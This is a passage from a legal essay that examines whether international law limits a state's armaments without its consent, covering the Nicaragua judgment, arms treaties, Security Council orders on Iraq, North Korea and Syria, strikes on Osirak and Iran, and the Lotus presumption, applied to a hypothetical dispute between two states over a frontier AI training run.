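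However, the judges did not vote on the statement about armaments, and none of the formal conclusions at the end of the judgment concerns the size of Nicaragua's army. The list of topics at the beginning includes the right of states to choose their political system, ideology and alliances, but not armaments.

Whether the armaments statement counts as a holding matters less than it would in an English or American court, because even a holding would not bind A or B. Its weight for them depends on the Court's reasons, and the Court gave hardly any. It cited no treaty, earlier case or state practice. By contrast, when it considered whether customary law forbids intervention, it reviewed decades of declarations and treaties and asked whether states' behaviour fitted them.

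The Court dealt with the question of armaments in one sentence, without hearing argument for the other side. The United States was absent and, as the Court acknowledged, had never presented its complaints about Nicaragua's politics and alliances as legal arguments. A good advocate for the United States might have argued that a sufficiently menacing build-up breaches some general duty, and the judges would then have had to explain why it does not.

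This weakens some parts of the armaments statement more than others. One part is the negative claim that, in 1986, no general rule limited the size of a state's army. Practice is hard to cite for the absence of a rule, and the natural way to refute the claim would be to produce such a rule, which nobody did.

Paragraph 207 of the judgment also contains a little evidence for the negative part. The Court noted that American officials had sometimes justified intervening in a country by citing, for example, its ideology or "the level of its armaments", but that these were statements of policy and not claims about existing law. If even the government that objected most strongly did not claim to be enforcing a legal limit, there probably wasn't one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Court was examining whether states had a right to intervene, not whether the law limited their arms.

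The other part is the claim that a limit can bind only a state that has accepted it. This positive theory of how such rules arise does need support, and the Court offered none. A's lawyers can cite the negative part with some confidence, but if a customary limit on armaments ever emerged, they would be unwise to rely on the theory alone to escape it.

Three judges dissented on self-defence. One of them, Oda (1986), argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Oda* that the Court should have dismissed the main claims because of the treaty reservation, and that the dispute was not one for judges at all. If he was right, the Court should not have reached the question of armaments in paragraph 269. Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, also objected mainly on jurisdiction. He found it "eccentric, if not perverse" to decide the case without the treaties that governed the two countries' conduct. He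 did not discuss the build-up, but we can infer little from this, because a judge who thinks the Court lacks jurisdiction has little reason to comment on every point of substance.

Schwebel's dissent is the most telling because he did discuss Nicaragua's military build-up. He wrote that the Sandinistas began a build-up "unprecedented in Central America" as soon as they took power, well before anyone threatened them. He recorded that by 1983 the United States was demanding that they cut it back, and that levels of armed forces were among the subjects of the regional Contadora peace talks. Yet he rested the American legal case on Nicaragua's support for the rebels in El Salvador, which he considered equivalent to an armed attack. He did not argue that the size of Nicaragua's army was unlawful, although he was looking for breaches by Nicaragua and wrote at great length about the ones he found.

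## Has any state been bound by an arms limit it did not accept?

The judges in *Nicaragua* cited no practice to support the armaments statement, but states have negotiated over weapons for more than a century, so there is plenty to test it against. Refuting the claim that only accepted rules can limit a state's arms would take one clear case of a state that had a legal duty to give up weapons and had never consented to that duty. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as consent.

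### Limits that states agreed to

In the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy capped the tonnage of their largest warships. Japan could have 315,000 tons of battleships to America's 525,000, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan resented its smaller share. It gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed. This would have breached the treaty a year earlier, but by then it broke no treaty limit.

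The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a bargain between two groups of states. The five that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate on disarmament. Every other party promised never to acquire them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check this through inspections known as safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) ban possession by all their parties.

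All three treaties let a party withdraw after about three months' notice. This is only weak evidence that no general rule bans these weapons. A state would gain little by leaving the biological convention if a general rule still bound it, but the Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war, also have exit clauses. In its 1996 advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice noted that no state had ever used those clauses and that most of the rules in the humanitarian treaties had become customary law anyway.

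New START was the last treaty capping the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the caps voluntarily. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep observing them for at least a year after expiry if the United States did the same. According to the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026), Washington never formally replied. The ministry concluded that neither the treaty nor their voluntary declarations still bound the two countries, and that each could decide for itself what to do next.

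This is true of New START. Either country may now deploy a 1,551st warhead without breaching the treaty, although each remains responsible for any earlier breaches, which each accuses the other of. Both countries are still parties to the NPT, so Article VI still obliges them to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no numerical limit, so it doesn't replace the cap.

Even people who deplore the expiry of New START don't claim that a general rule has replaced it. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) urges the five NPT nuclear powers to agree to freeze the size of their forces, which would make little sense if the law already required a freeze. The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no negotiations on a new treaty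 had begun.

### Limits on defeated states

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and barred the country from having tanks, submarines or an air force. The Allies wrote the terms and threatened to resume the war if Germany refused them, so Germany signed. This is hard to call acceptance in any ordinary sense.

The Versailles limits on Germany were still formally treaty obligations, and the law of the time did not treat coercion as a reason to void a peace treaty. When Hitler announced in 1935 that Germany was rearming, the Council of the League of Nations condemned Germany for failing to respect its undertakings. The law has since changed. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter, though the convention does not rule out terms imposed on an aggressor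 in conformity with the Charter.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice listed the treaties that restrict the acquisition, manufacture and possession of nuclear weapons. Alongside the NPT, it included treaties that imposed limits on states: the 1947 peace treaties, the 1955 treaty that restored Austria's independence and the 1990 settlement on German reunification. If the Court meant acceptance in the same formal sense in *Nicaragua*, a state that signs a treaty reluctantly has still accepted its limits.

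Germany in 1945 is an awkward case for the armaments statement, though I would not call it a refutation. The Allies took over supreme authority in the country and disarmed it, and no German government remained to sign anything. It would be rather a fiction to say that the occupiers consented on Germany's behalf. But the Allies mostly dismantled the German armed forces themselves, which isn't the same as placing a functioning state under a duty to limit its arms.

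### Orders from the Security Council

The better candidates for a refutation come from the UN Security Council, which has several times ordered a particular state to give up weapons.

The UN Security Council imposed arms limits on Iraq in 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Under resolution 687, Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and had to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq already owed the nuclear obligation as a party to the NPT. The other limits were new, since the chemical weapons convention did not exist yet, Iraq had signed the biological one without ratifying it, and no treaty limited its missiles. But the Council made the formal ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance, and Iraq accepted within days, complaining that it had no other choice. Germany had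 likewise accepted the Versailles limits under pressure, though Iraq's limits also had the Council's authority behind them.

The Council's order later became part of a legal case for using force. According to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming that Iraq had materially breached the ceasefire resolution, rather than by claiming preventive self-defence.

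North Korea did not accept the arms limits that the Security Council imposed on it in 2006. It had joined the NPT in 1985, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with effect from the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, when it suspended an earlier withdrawal. Other governments disputed this, and the treaty's parties have never settled whether North Korea is still one of them. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Five days later the Council adopted resolution 1718, demanding that North Korea retract its withdrawal and deciding that it must abandon its nuclear weapons and its ballistic missile programme. North Korea's ambassador immediately rejected the resolution.

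Those who think North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was invalid can still trace its nuclear obligation to that treaty. But the NPT does not restrict missiles. The missile obligation comes from the Security Council alone, and North Korea opposed it from the start.

Syria's obligation to give up its chemical weapons came from both a treaty and a Security Council resolution. Syria had a large chemical arsenal and, until 2013, no treaty obligation to give it up. It was a party to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans using chemical weapons in war but not having them. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to strike. On 14 September Syria submitted its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would bind it a month later. On 27 September, before the convention took effect for Syria, the Council adopted resolution 2118.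 The resolution condemned the *use* of chemical weapons in Syria as a violation of international law, but on possession it instead decided that Syria "shall not" develop, stockpile or retain such weapons. If the Council had believed that Syria was already breaking the law by keeping the arsenal, it could have condemned that too.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, so they cannot have breached it. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Security Council condemned the tests in resolution 1172, called on both countries to stop developing the weapons and urged them to join the treaty. It did not invoke its enforcement powers, and both countries kept their arsenals. Politics surely explains part of this outcome, but we would also expect it if neither country was already obliged to forgo nuclear weapons.

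### Does joining the UN count as consent?

The Security Council's limit on North Korea's missiles is consistent with the Nicaragua statement on armaments only if North Korea accepted that limit when it joined the UN in 1991. There is a good textual argument that it did, because the UN Charter is a treaty and Article 25 commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. On this argument, a member is bound even by decisions it opposes.

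The objection is that a new member accepts a procedure for making rules, which is very different from accepting a particular rule. When North Korea joined in 1991, it could not have known what the Council would order fifteen years later. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and staying outside the UN is impractical for almost every state. If consent this general is enough, the armaments statement is compatible with any arms limit the Council adopts, and it protects states much less than its wording suggests.

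Accepting a rule-making procedure can reasonably count as accepting its results when a state accepts the procedure by a deliberate act, as it does by ratifying the Charter, where it can read the text of Article 25. States perform no comparable act for custom. Without this distinction, someone could argue that every state accepts custom in advance by taking part in an international system where custom forms, and the armaments statement would then exclude nothing.

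So the Council's orders fit the armaments statement only on the theory of consent in advance. Anyone who rejects that theory should conclude that the statement is false, because North Korea would then be under an arms limit it never accepted.

The Council has used this power sparingly. In 2004, resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors, but it did not limit the states' own arsenals.

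### Osirak

The states discussed so far had weapons or had been ordered to give them up. Frontier AI looks more like a disputed nuclear programme, because a rival may fear what the programme will make possible long before anyone uses it to build a weapon.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq meant to use the reactor for nuclear weapons and said that the attack was self-defence. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in *Resolution 487* (1981) as a clear violation of the UN Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to set up programmes of "technological and nuclear development".

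A's lawyers would be glad to find the word "technological" there, but they should read the rest of the sentence. The Council confined the right to peaceful purposes and to programmes consistent with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It had also noted that Iraq was a party to the NPT, had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities and, according to the IAEA, was complying with them. The Council was therefore describing the right of a state that had accepted limits and seemed to be keeping to them. (After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme.)

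The Council treated Israel differently, which supports the armaments statement. It noted that Israel had not joined the NPT and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards, but it did not accuse Israel of breaking any rule by leaving them uninspected.

The United States voted for the resolution. Its position, as quoted by Just Security, was that a state may not use force in self-defence solely because another state has the military capacity to injure or even destroy it. This concerns the right to use force and doesn't settle whether the capacity itself is lawful. But if the United States had thought the capacity was illegal, it would probably have said so.

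### Iran

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970, so unlike Israel it has accepted a limit. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution on Iran's non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. A UN official told the Security Council the next day that the resolution called on Iran to remedy this urgently (UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2025). By then Israel had begun bombing Iran. On 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

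Israel justified its attack on Iran mainly as self-defence against an existential and imminent threat, and cited the IAEA's finding of non-compliance as support. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) forwarded a letter in which Israel's foreign minister made this case and called the operation the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. If breach of an accepted rule is what makes a weapons programme unlawful, we might expect the attackers to have relied mainly on the IAEA's finding.

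The United States did not mention the NPT or safeguards. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), it said its objective was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, but the legal justification it claimed was the collective self-defence of Israel against a state with a long history of attacks.

Iran replied in its UN Mission's *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025) that neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack, and that the strikes violated its right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV. It denied that any breach of safeguards had been proven. It also cited *Nicaragua*, but only for the Court's holding on self-defence. The Court's statement on armaments would have been little use to Iran, which denies wanting nuclear weapons and has in any case accepted a rule against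 them.

Iravani (2025), in *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative*, had already told the Council that the Israeli strikes fell squarely within the scope of resolution 487. The parallel with 1981 is good for the ban on force, which protects a state even if it has broken a treaty. It is weaker for the right to nuclear development, because the inspectors vouched for Iraq in 1981, whereas the IAEA's board had found against Iran the day before the 2025 attack.

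The legal position changed again before the second war. On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council that they were triggering the return of older resolutions that ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The resolutions were to take effect again 30 days later. Iran, Russia and China deny that the notification was valid. If it was, Iran had a second obligation to stop enriching, separate from the NPT.

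When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, the American government did not rely on that obligation either. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) described the campaign as the latest stage of an ongoing armed conflict and invoked self-defence, both America's own and Israel's. The State Department's legal adviser gave a fuller account in an April memorandum, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduced as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). The adviser did not rely on an imminent attack, because on this view the United States was still in the earlier conflict.

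The memorandum comes closest to an argument from capability in a footnote. The adviser wrote there that self-defence cannot require a state to wait until an openly hostile country has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the last real chance to act comes before that country obtains the weapon. Elsewhere, the adviser listed defiance of safeguards as one factor policymakers may weigh in judging whether a nuclear attack is imminent. The adviser also called Iran's nuclear programme "illicit" without naming the rule it broke.

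Just Security had already criticised the American case on its own terms. It argued that an existing armed conflict does not show that a state was entitled to start using force, that the June 2025 fighting had ended in a ceasefire, and that the American letter identified no armed attack by Iran on Israel that could support collective self-defence. None of these criticisms depends on whether Iran had kept its nuclear promises.

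According to the United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns*, the Arab League's observer complained to the Security Council on the first day of the war that Israel claimed to be stopping Iran from getting nuclear weapons while refusing to join the NPT or accept safeguards itself. This is a fair charge of double standards, but the legal difference follows from the armaments statement. Iran has nuclear obligations that Israel lacks because only Iran joined the treaty.

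The attackers' silence about the NPT is poor evidence that Iran had broken no obligations. A breach of a treaty does not entitle anyone to bomb the state that breached it, so a government defending an air strike has to argue self-defence, whatever it thinks about safeguards. Nobody in this exchange of letters identified a general rule against acquiring a dangerous capability. When governments named a nuclear obligation that Iran had broken, it was one that Iran had accepted.

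### Does custom ban the possession of any weapon?

A state can refuse to sign a treaty, and a powerful one can block the Security Council. Customary law is therefore the best hope for a state that wants to show another is bound by an arms limit it never accepted. To tell whether custom has ever produced such a limit, we have to separate having a weapon from using it, because many bans on use apply to every state.

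The evidence suggests that international law does not generally ban possession of nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice did not rule directly on possession in 1996, because the UN General Assembly had asked it only about threat and use. But some governments argued that possession itself is an unlawful threat of force. The Court accepted that possession may suggest a readiness to use the weapons, but said that whether this readiness is an unlawful threat depends on what kind of force the state has in mind. The Court would not have needed to consider this if possession were illegal in itself. It also observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, and that many negotiations on nuclear weapons had not produced a general prohibition like those for biological and chemical weapons.

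The General Assembly repeatedly asked states to conclude a convention against using nuclear weapons. The Court took this as a sign that many governments wanted a specific ban, and it did not find that such a ban already existed as custom. By the same reasoning, governments that urge India, Pakistan and Israel to join the NPT suggest that these states have no equivalent duty while they stay out.

In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty that bans the possession of nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state joined. The United States, Britain and France announced at once that they would never join, and that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law.

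The Marshall Islands tried to use customary international law to bind states to duties in a treaty they had not joined. In 2014 it sued India and Pakistan, among others, arguing that the duties in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate disarmament and end the arms race had become custom, and that both countries were breaching them by enlarging and improving their arsenals. In 2016 the International Court of Justice dismissed the cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them, so it never decided whether the custom existed.

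Chemical weapons are a more promising case for B. By 2025, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. But near-universal membership is weaker evidence of custom than it seems. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the Court pointed out that states which follow a treaty because they have joined it provide little evidence of a custom that binds everybody else. The more countries join, the fewer are left whose behaviour could show such a custom. Members' treatment of the outsiders is also evidence, and mostly they ask them to join. Likewise, in 2013 the Security Council gave Syria a new obligation instead of condemning it for breaking an existing one.

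Biological weapons are the strongest case of a limit that may bind states that did not accept it. No government, including those that never joined the convention, openly admits to having them or claims a right to have them. Accused states deny the facts instead of defending a right to the weapons, which lends some support to a rule against them. But a government might also deny having them because they are hated or because it wants to keep them secret, and under the test in *Lotus* abstention counts only if it comes from a sense of duty. A customary ban on possessing biological weapons may well exist, but no international court has had to decide, because no state outside the convention has openly kept a stockpile and defended its right to do so.

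The doubtful phrase in paragraph 269 therefore remains untested. The nuclear-armed states objected openly to a ban on possession from the start, so it would not bind them even under the ordinary rules of custom. A test of whether silence counts as acceptance would require a state that said nothing while a ban on possession was forming and then claimed a right to have the weapon.

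## Does the Lotus presumption still hold?

Suppose B has searched the treaties, the Security Council's orders and custom, and found nothing that clearly forbids A's training run. A's lawyers will rely on the *Lotus* presumption, and B's lawyers will reply that it is outdated. Serdy, who defends the 1927 judgment, admits that nearly everyone disapproves of it today. But Vöhringer (2021) observes in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* that some university courses still teach the presumption as the ground rule of international law.

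The two camps are partly talking about different things, because lawyers use the name *Lotus* for at least three claims:

- States make all international law by consent, so no rule can bind a state that has not agreed to it.
- When the law neither forbids nor permits an act, the act is lawful.
- Nobody can hold that a state broke the law without identifying the rule it broke.

We can call these the consent theory, the gap-filling rule and the accuser's burden. Under the accuser's burden alone, B's complaint fails if no rule supports it, but no judge has to declare the training run lawful. The gap-filling rule gives A more, because it requires a judge who finds no such rule to declare the run lawful.

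### Law without consent

The judges of 1927 derived the presumption from the idea that the rules binding on states come from their own free will. Vöhringer traces this idea to nineteenth-century German writers such as Georg Jellinek, who were answering the English philosopher John Austin. Austin had argued that no law can bind a sovereign because nobody is above it. Jellinek replied that a sovereign can bind itself. If states can acquire obligations only by binding themselves, then a state that has not done so is free, and the *Lotus* presumption follows.

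This is wrong as an account of international law today. Vöhringer gives the example of a state that has never ratified the Convention against Torture and has never said that torture is unlawful. It still breaks international law if it tortures people, because the ban is a peremptory norm, and it can't escape the ban by signing a treaty with another state that also wants to torture. International courts don't always look for consent either. In 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that weapons states may not use against each other are also banned in civil wars. The tribunal cited some state practice, but it relied mainly on "elementary considerations of humanity and common sense".

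Vöhringer argues that the presumption can hold even if the theory is rejected, because it requires a judge to look for a prohibition without specifying where prohibitions come from. A judge can presume that a state's conduct is lawful, look for a prohibition in treaties, custom, Security Council resolutions and even moral principles, and find for the state only if none of them contains one. The growth of international law since 1927 makes it less likely that a judge will find no prohibition, but it doesn't settle how to decide the case when there is none.

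This seems right, but it weakens A's case, because "We never agreed to that" is no longer a complete answer to a customary rule or a general duty. It also weakens the armaments statement, whose claim that only accepted rules can limit a state's weapons looks like the consent theory applied to one subject.

### Two cases from 1951

If the presumption were dead, we would expect the International Court of Justice to have started asking states for authorisation. Mostly it has not.

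In 1935 Norway reserved a belt of sea along its northern coast for its own fishermen. It measured the belt from straight lines between outlying islands and rocks, which enclosed more water than lines that followed the shore. British trawlers fished there, and Britain sued. As Vöhringer points out, the Court in the *Fisheries* case of 1951 asked whether any rule stopped Norway from drawing such lines, not whether a rule authorised it to do so. The Court concluded that the lines were "not contrary to international law".

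The case is less one-sided than this suggests. Britain had argued that the sea is free to everybody, so a state that wants to close part of it to others should have to justify doing so. The Court accepted that a sea boundary always has an international aspect and cannot depend on the coastal state's will alone. It also gave reasons why Norway's lines were justified, including the shape of the coast and other states' long toleration of the lines. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato called the argument over which state had to justify its position a stalemate. He concluded more generally that whenever a state claims a freedom under international law, it restricts the freedom of some other state, so no freedom takes priority. *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*, a chapter that compares *Lotus* with a later opinion on nuclear weapons, quotes this conclusion.

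D'Amato's point is strong when two states want to use the same stretch of water. State A's training run on its own soil doesn't take anything from state B in that sense. It may endanger B, but B's complaint would then be about harm, and we would need to ask which rules protect states from it.

The other case from 1951 concerned Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian politician whom his government blamed for a failed revolt. In January 1949 he took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. The Court ruled in 1950 that Colombia had breached a regional convention by granting him asylum, and the two countries then disagreed about whether Colombia had to hand him over. In *Haya de la Torre* the Court held that the convention's silence on this question "cannot be interpreted as imposing an obligation" to surrender him.

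Vöhringer goes too far in treating this as pure *Lotus* reasoning, in which the absence of a duty left Colombia free to do as it liked. The Court also held that the asylum had to end, and it left the two governments to work out how. Haya de la Torre stayed in the embassy until 1954. The convention's silence freed Colombia from one particular duty but did not make the asylum lawful. Similarly, if A were under a general duty to control dangerous projects, the lack of a rule about AI training would let A choose its methods but would not release it from the duty.

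### The nuclear weapons opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "in any circumstance permitted under ...". The word "permitted" reopened the argument between France and Turkey over whether a state needs a rule permitting its conduct or may act unless a rule prohibits it.

According to paragraph 21 of the 1996 opinion, some governments objected to the word "permitted" in the General Assembly's question because it implied that a state may use nuclear weapons only if a treaty or custom authorises it. They said this contradicted the basis of international law, which they took to be sovereignty and consent, and they quoted *Lotus* and the armaments statement from *Nicaragua* in support. Other governments replied that the standing of *Lotus* in modern law was doubtful and that a collision at sea was very different from the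 use of nuclear weapons. They added that the armaments statement was about possessing weapons and had no bearing on threatening or using them.

That last reply would not help B much, because B objects to what A is building, not to anything A has done with it. If the armaments statement applies to AI at all, it applies at the building stage.

The International Court of Justice declined to choose between the two camps. In *Lotus*, the Permanent Court had relied on the wording of the question, which asked what principles Turkey had violated. This time the question asked what was "permitted", which suggested the opposite approach, but the judges refused to be guided by the wording. They said the question's real aim was to determine whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was legal or illegal. In paragraph 22 they noted that the nuclear-armed states before them either accepted or did not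 dispute that international law restricted their freedom to act, especially humanitarian law, the rules on how to conduct a war. The court therefore found the arguments about "permitted" and the burden of proof to be "without particular significance".

This was sensible in that case. If everybody agrees that armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers and must not cause unnecessary suffering, the judges can move straight to whether a nuclear weapon could ever meet these requirements. But A and B have no agreed body of law on training AI models, so a court hearing their dispute could not set aside the question of the default so easily.

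The Court did later take a side, at least about weapons. It found in paragraph 52 that no rule specifically authorises the use of nuclear weapons, but also that no rule makes the legality of any weapon depend on authorisation. It relied on state practice, in which states make a weapon illegal by prohibiting it. The Court then looked for a prohibition and decided that the old bans on poison and poison gas did not cover nuclear weapons, because states had always understood those bans to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. As we saw, it found no general ban in later treaties or custom either.

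The judges agreed unanimously that nothing in treaties or custom specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. If states needed authorisation, every use would have been unlawful and the Court would have had nothing more to decide. Instead, it held by eleven votes to three that there is no comprehensive and universal prohibition either, and then asked what humanitarian law required.

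Paragraph 52 is the best modern authority for A, but it is about weapons, and the Court based it on how states regulate them. Under Wani's reading of *Lotus*, each field of international law has its own starting point, so the paragraph shows that the law of weapons starts from freedom. If frontier AI is not a weapon, the paragraph supports A only by analogy.

### The inconclusive finding

In paragraph 105(2)(E), the International Court of Justice held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it said it could not conclude definitively whether such a threat or use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui carried it with his casting vote, as Huber had done in *Lotus*.

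Some of the Court's uncertainty was about facts. Britain had suggested that a low-yield weapon used against warships on the high seas, or against troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. But the Court said that no government defending limited use had explained precisely when it would be justified, or whether it would tend to escalate. The Court thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law, but lacked the material to be certain that every use would break that law. It was also unwilling to ignore every state's right to survive, or the policy of deterrence that a good part of the world had followed for decades.

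Hugh Handeyside, in a 2007 note on how the Court has treated *Lotus*, reads the inconclusive finding as a retreat from the presumption. If the Court had accepted the presumption, it would have called using the weapons as a last resort lawful, since it found no definite prohibition on such use, but it left the question open.

Vöhringer disagrees because, in his view, the judges had already found rules that generally prohibit the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and were unsure only about an exception for desperate self-defence. The gap-filling rule is for cases where no prohibition applies. A driver caught speeding who pleads a medical emergency can't win by arguing that people may do whatever the law does not forbid, because the law forbids speeding and the only question is whether there is an exception for emergencies.

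Vöhringer's reading explains the first half of the finding better than the second. If a prohibition applied and nobody could establish an exception, using the weapons would seem to be unlawful, but the Court did not conclude that either. The Court was also unsure how far the prohibition reached, since it could not tell whether every use would violate humanitarian law. The gap-filling rule should resolve that kind of doubt in a state's favour, so Handeyside seems right that the Court passed up a chance to apply it. That does not mean the Court rejected the rule, and it did not say in the opinion that it had.

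The judges disagreed about what they had decided. Judge Guillaume, who voted against the paragraph, thought it meant that the law gave no guidance in such extreme circumstances. He concluded that if the law is silent, "States remain free to act as they intend" (quoted in *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*). Judge Shahabuddeen feared that readers of *Lotus* would draw this inference, and he counted that as a reason to dissent (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*).

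Bedjaoui (1996), in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, denied that the Court's opinion on nuclear weapons could be read as permission. He wrote that the Permanent Court had given Turkey a green light in 1927 because it saw no red one, whereas the present Court gave no signal either way. He wanted lawyers to give *Lotus* only "very limited application" to nuclear weapons. In his view, it reflected a time when international society had few institutions and the law did little more than let independent states coexist. Since then, states had built a law of cooperation, with duties that each state owes to all the others and norms from which none may depart. He thought the law on nuclear weapons was changing, with the old rule already defunct and its successor not yet in existence.

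Bedjaoui's view deserves some weight, because without his vote the paragraph would have failed. But he wrongly claimed that the Court had asserted that what international law does not expressly prohibit "is not therefore authorized". He conceded that the judges who supported the paragraph probably each interpreted it in their own way. His view that the old rule is gone and the new one does not yet exist is also a problem for B, because A can't have broken a rule that doesn't exist yet.

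Judge Higgins said in her dissent that the majority had in effect pronounced a *non liquet*, a finding that the law does not settle the question, on the most important issue (International Court of Justice, 1996). She thought it inconsistent for the Court to plead uncertainty about the law and the facts at the end of its opinion after rejecting, at the start, suggestions that the question was too vague or would force it to make up law. Theorists of international law had once been fond of debating whether it can have such gaps. According to *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (2008), the subject might have seemed banal by the 1990s if the Court had not revived it, perhaps by accident.

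It also matters that the Court was giving an advisory opinion, in which it can say that it does not know without any state winning or losing. If B sued A, the judges would have to grant or reject B's claim. If they were as uncertain about frontier AI as they were about nuclear weapons, they could hardly order A to stop or pay compensation, because they would not have found a breach.

### The Arrest Warrant case

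In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the Congolese foreign minister, over speeches he had made in the Congo that allegedly incited racial hatred. Belgium claimed universal jurisdiction, the power to try certain grave crimes wherever they happened and whoever committed them. Like Turkey in 1926, it argued that no rule forbade this. In 2002 the Court ruled that Yerodia was immune from arrest as a serving foreign minister, and did not decide whether Belgium could otherwise have tried him.

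In the International Court of Justice's *Arrest Warrant (Joint Sep. Op.)* (2002), Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal described the famous passage in *Lotus* as "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and said that other tendencies had significantly overtaken the era it came from. They also warned that applying the passage would have clear dangers in some fields of international law, and cited Shahabuddeen's dissent on nuclear weapons. Serdy calls the high-water remark the closest that the International Court of Justice has come to disowning *Lotus*, though it came from three judges and not the Court as a whole.

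The three judges' method was closer to *Lotus* than their language suggests. They surveyed national laws and judgments and found virtually no practice of universal jurisdiction in its pure form. If Belgium had needed a permission based on custom, this finding would have nearly defeated its case. But the judges said that the lack of practice did not necessarily make such jurisdiction unlawful, and that no national judgment showed a belief that it was illegal. They called state practice "neutral", looked for other evidence, and found some indications that states did not regard universal jurisdiction over certain crimes as unlawful. They also accepted that the passage in *Lotus* had "continuing potential" for international crimes.

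In her dissent (International Court of Justice, 2002), Judge Van den Wyngaert, whom Belgium had appointed for the case, applied what she called the "Lotus" test. She argued first that international law does not prohibit universal jurisdiction over war crimes and crimes against humanity, and then that it permits it. A cautious lawyer for A would also make both arguments, because it is risky to rest a whole defence on the absence of a prohibition when three judges have said that the idea is outdated.

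### Kosovo

On 17 February 2008 Kosovo's leaders declared independence from Serbia, and the General Assembly later asked the Court whether the declaration accorded with international law. In July 2010 the Court answered, by ten votes to four, that the declaration did not violate international law.

The Court said that it did not have to decide whether international law gave Kosovo a right to declare independence, because an act may not violate the law and still not be the exercise of a right under it. The judges contrasted their task with that of Canada's Supreme Court in its 1998 Quebec case, where the Canadian government had asked whether Quebec had a right to secede. *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* counts the Kosovo opinion as confirming the approach of *Lotus* and the 1996 opinion, in which judges look for an obligation rather than an authorisation.

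A court that cleared A's training run in the same terms would likewise leave A with only a liberty, not a right.

Judge Bruno Simma voted with the majority but criticized it for inferring permissibility directly from the lack of a prohibition. He called this approach "redolent of nineteenth-century positivism", a phrase that Vöhringer quotes. He thought international law might be neutral or deliberately silent about an act, or might tolerate it without approving of it. If so, "prohibited" and "permitted" are not the only two possible answers, and the Court should at least have considered whether Kosovo had a positive entitlement.

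This is a good objection to the gap-filling rule, which leaves no room for the law to be neutral. It is a little unfair to the majority, which was careful to say only that the declaration broke no rule. It also helps B very little, because a state that does something the law merely tolerates has not breached an obligation.

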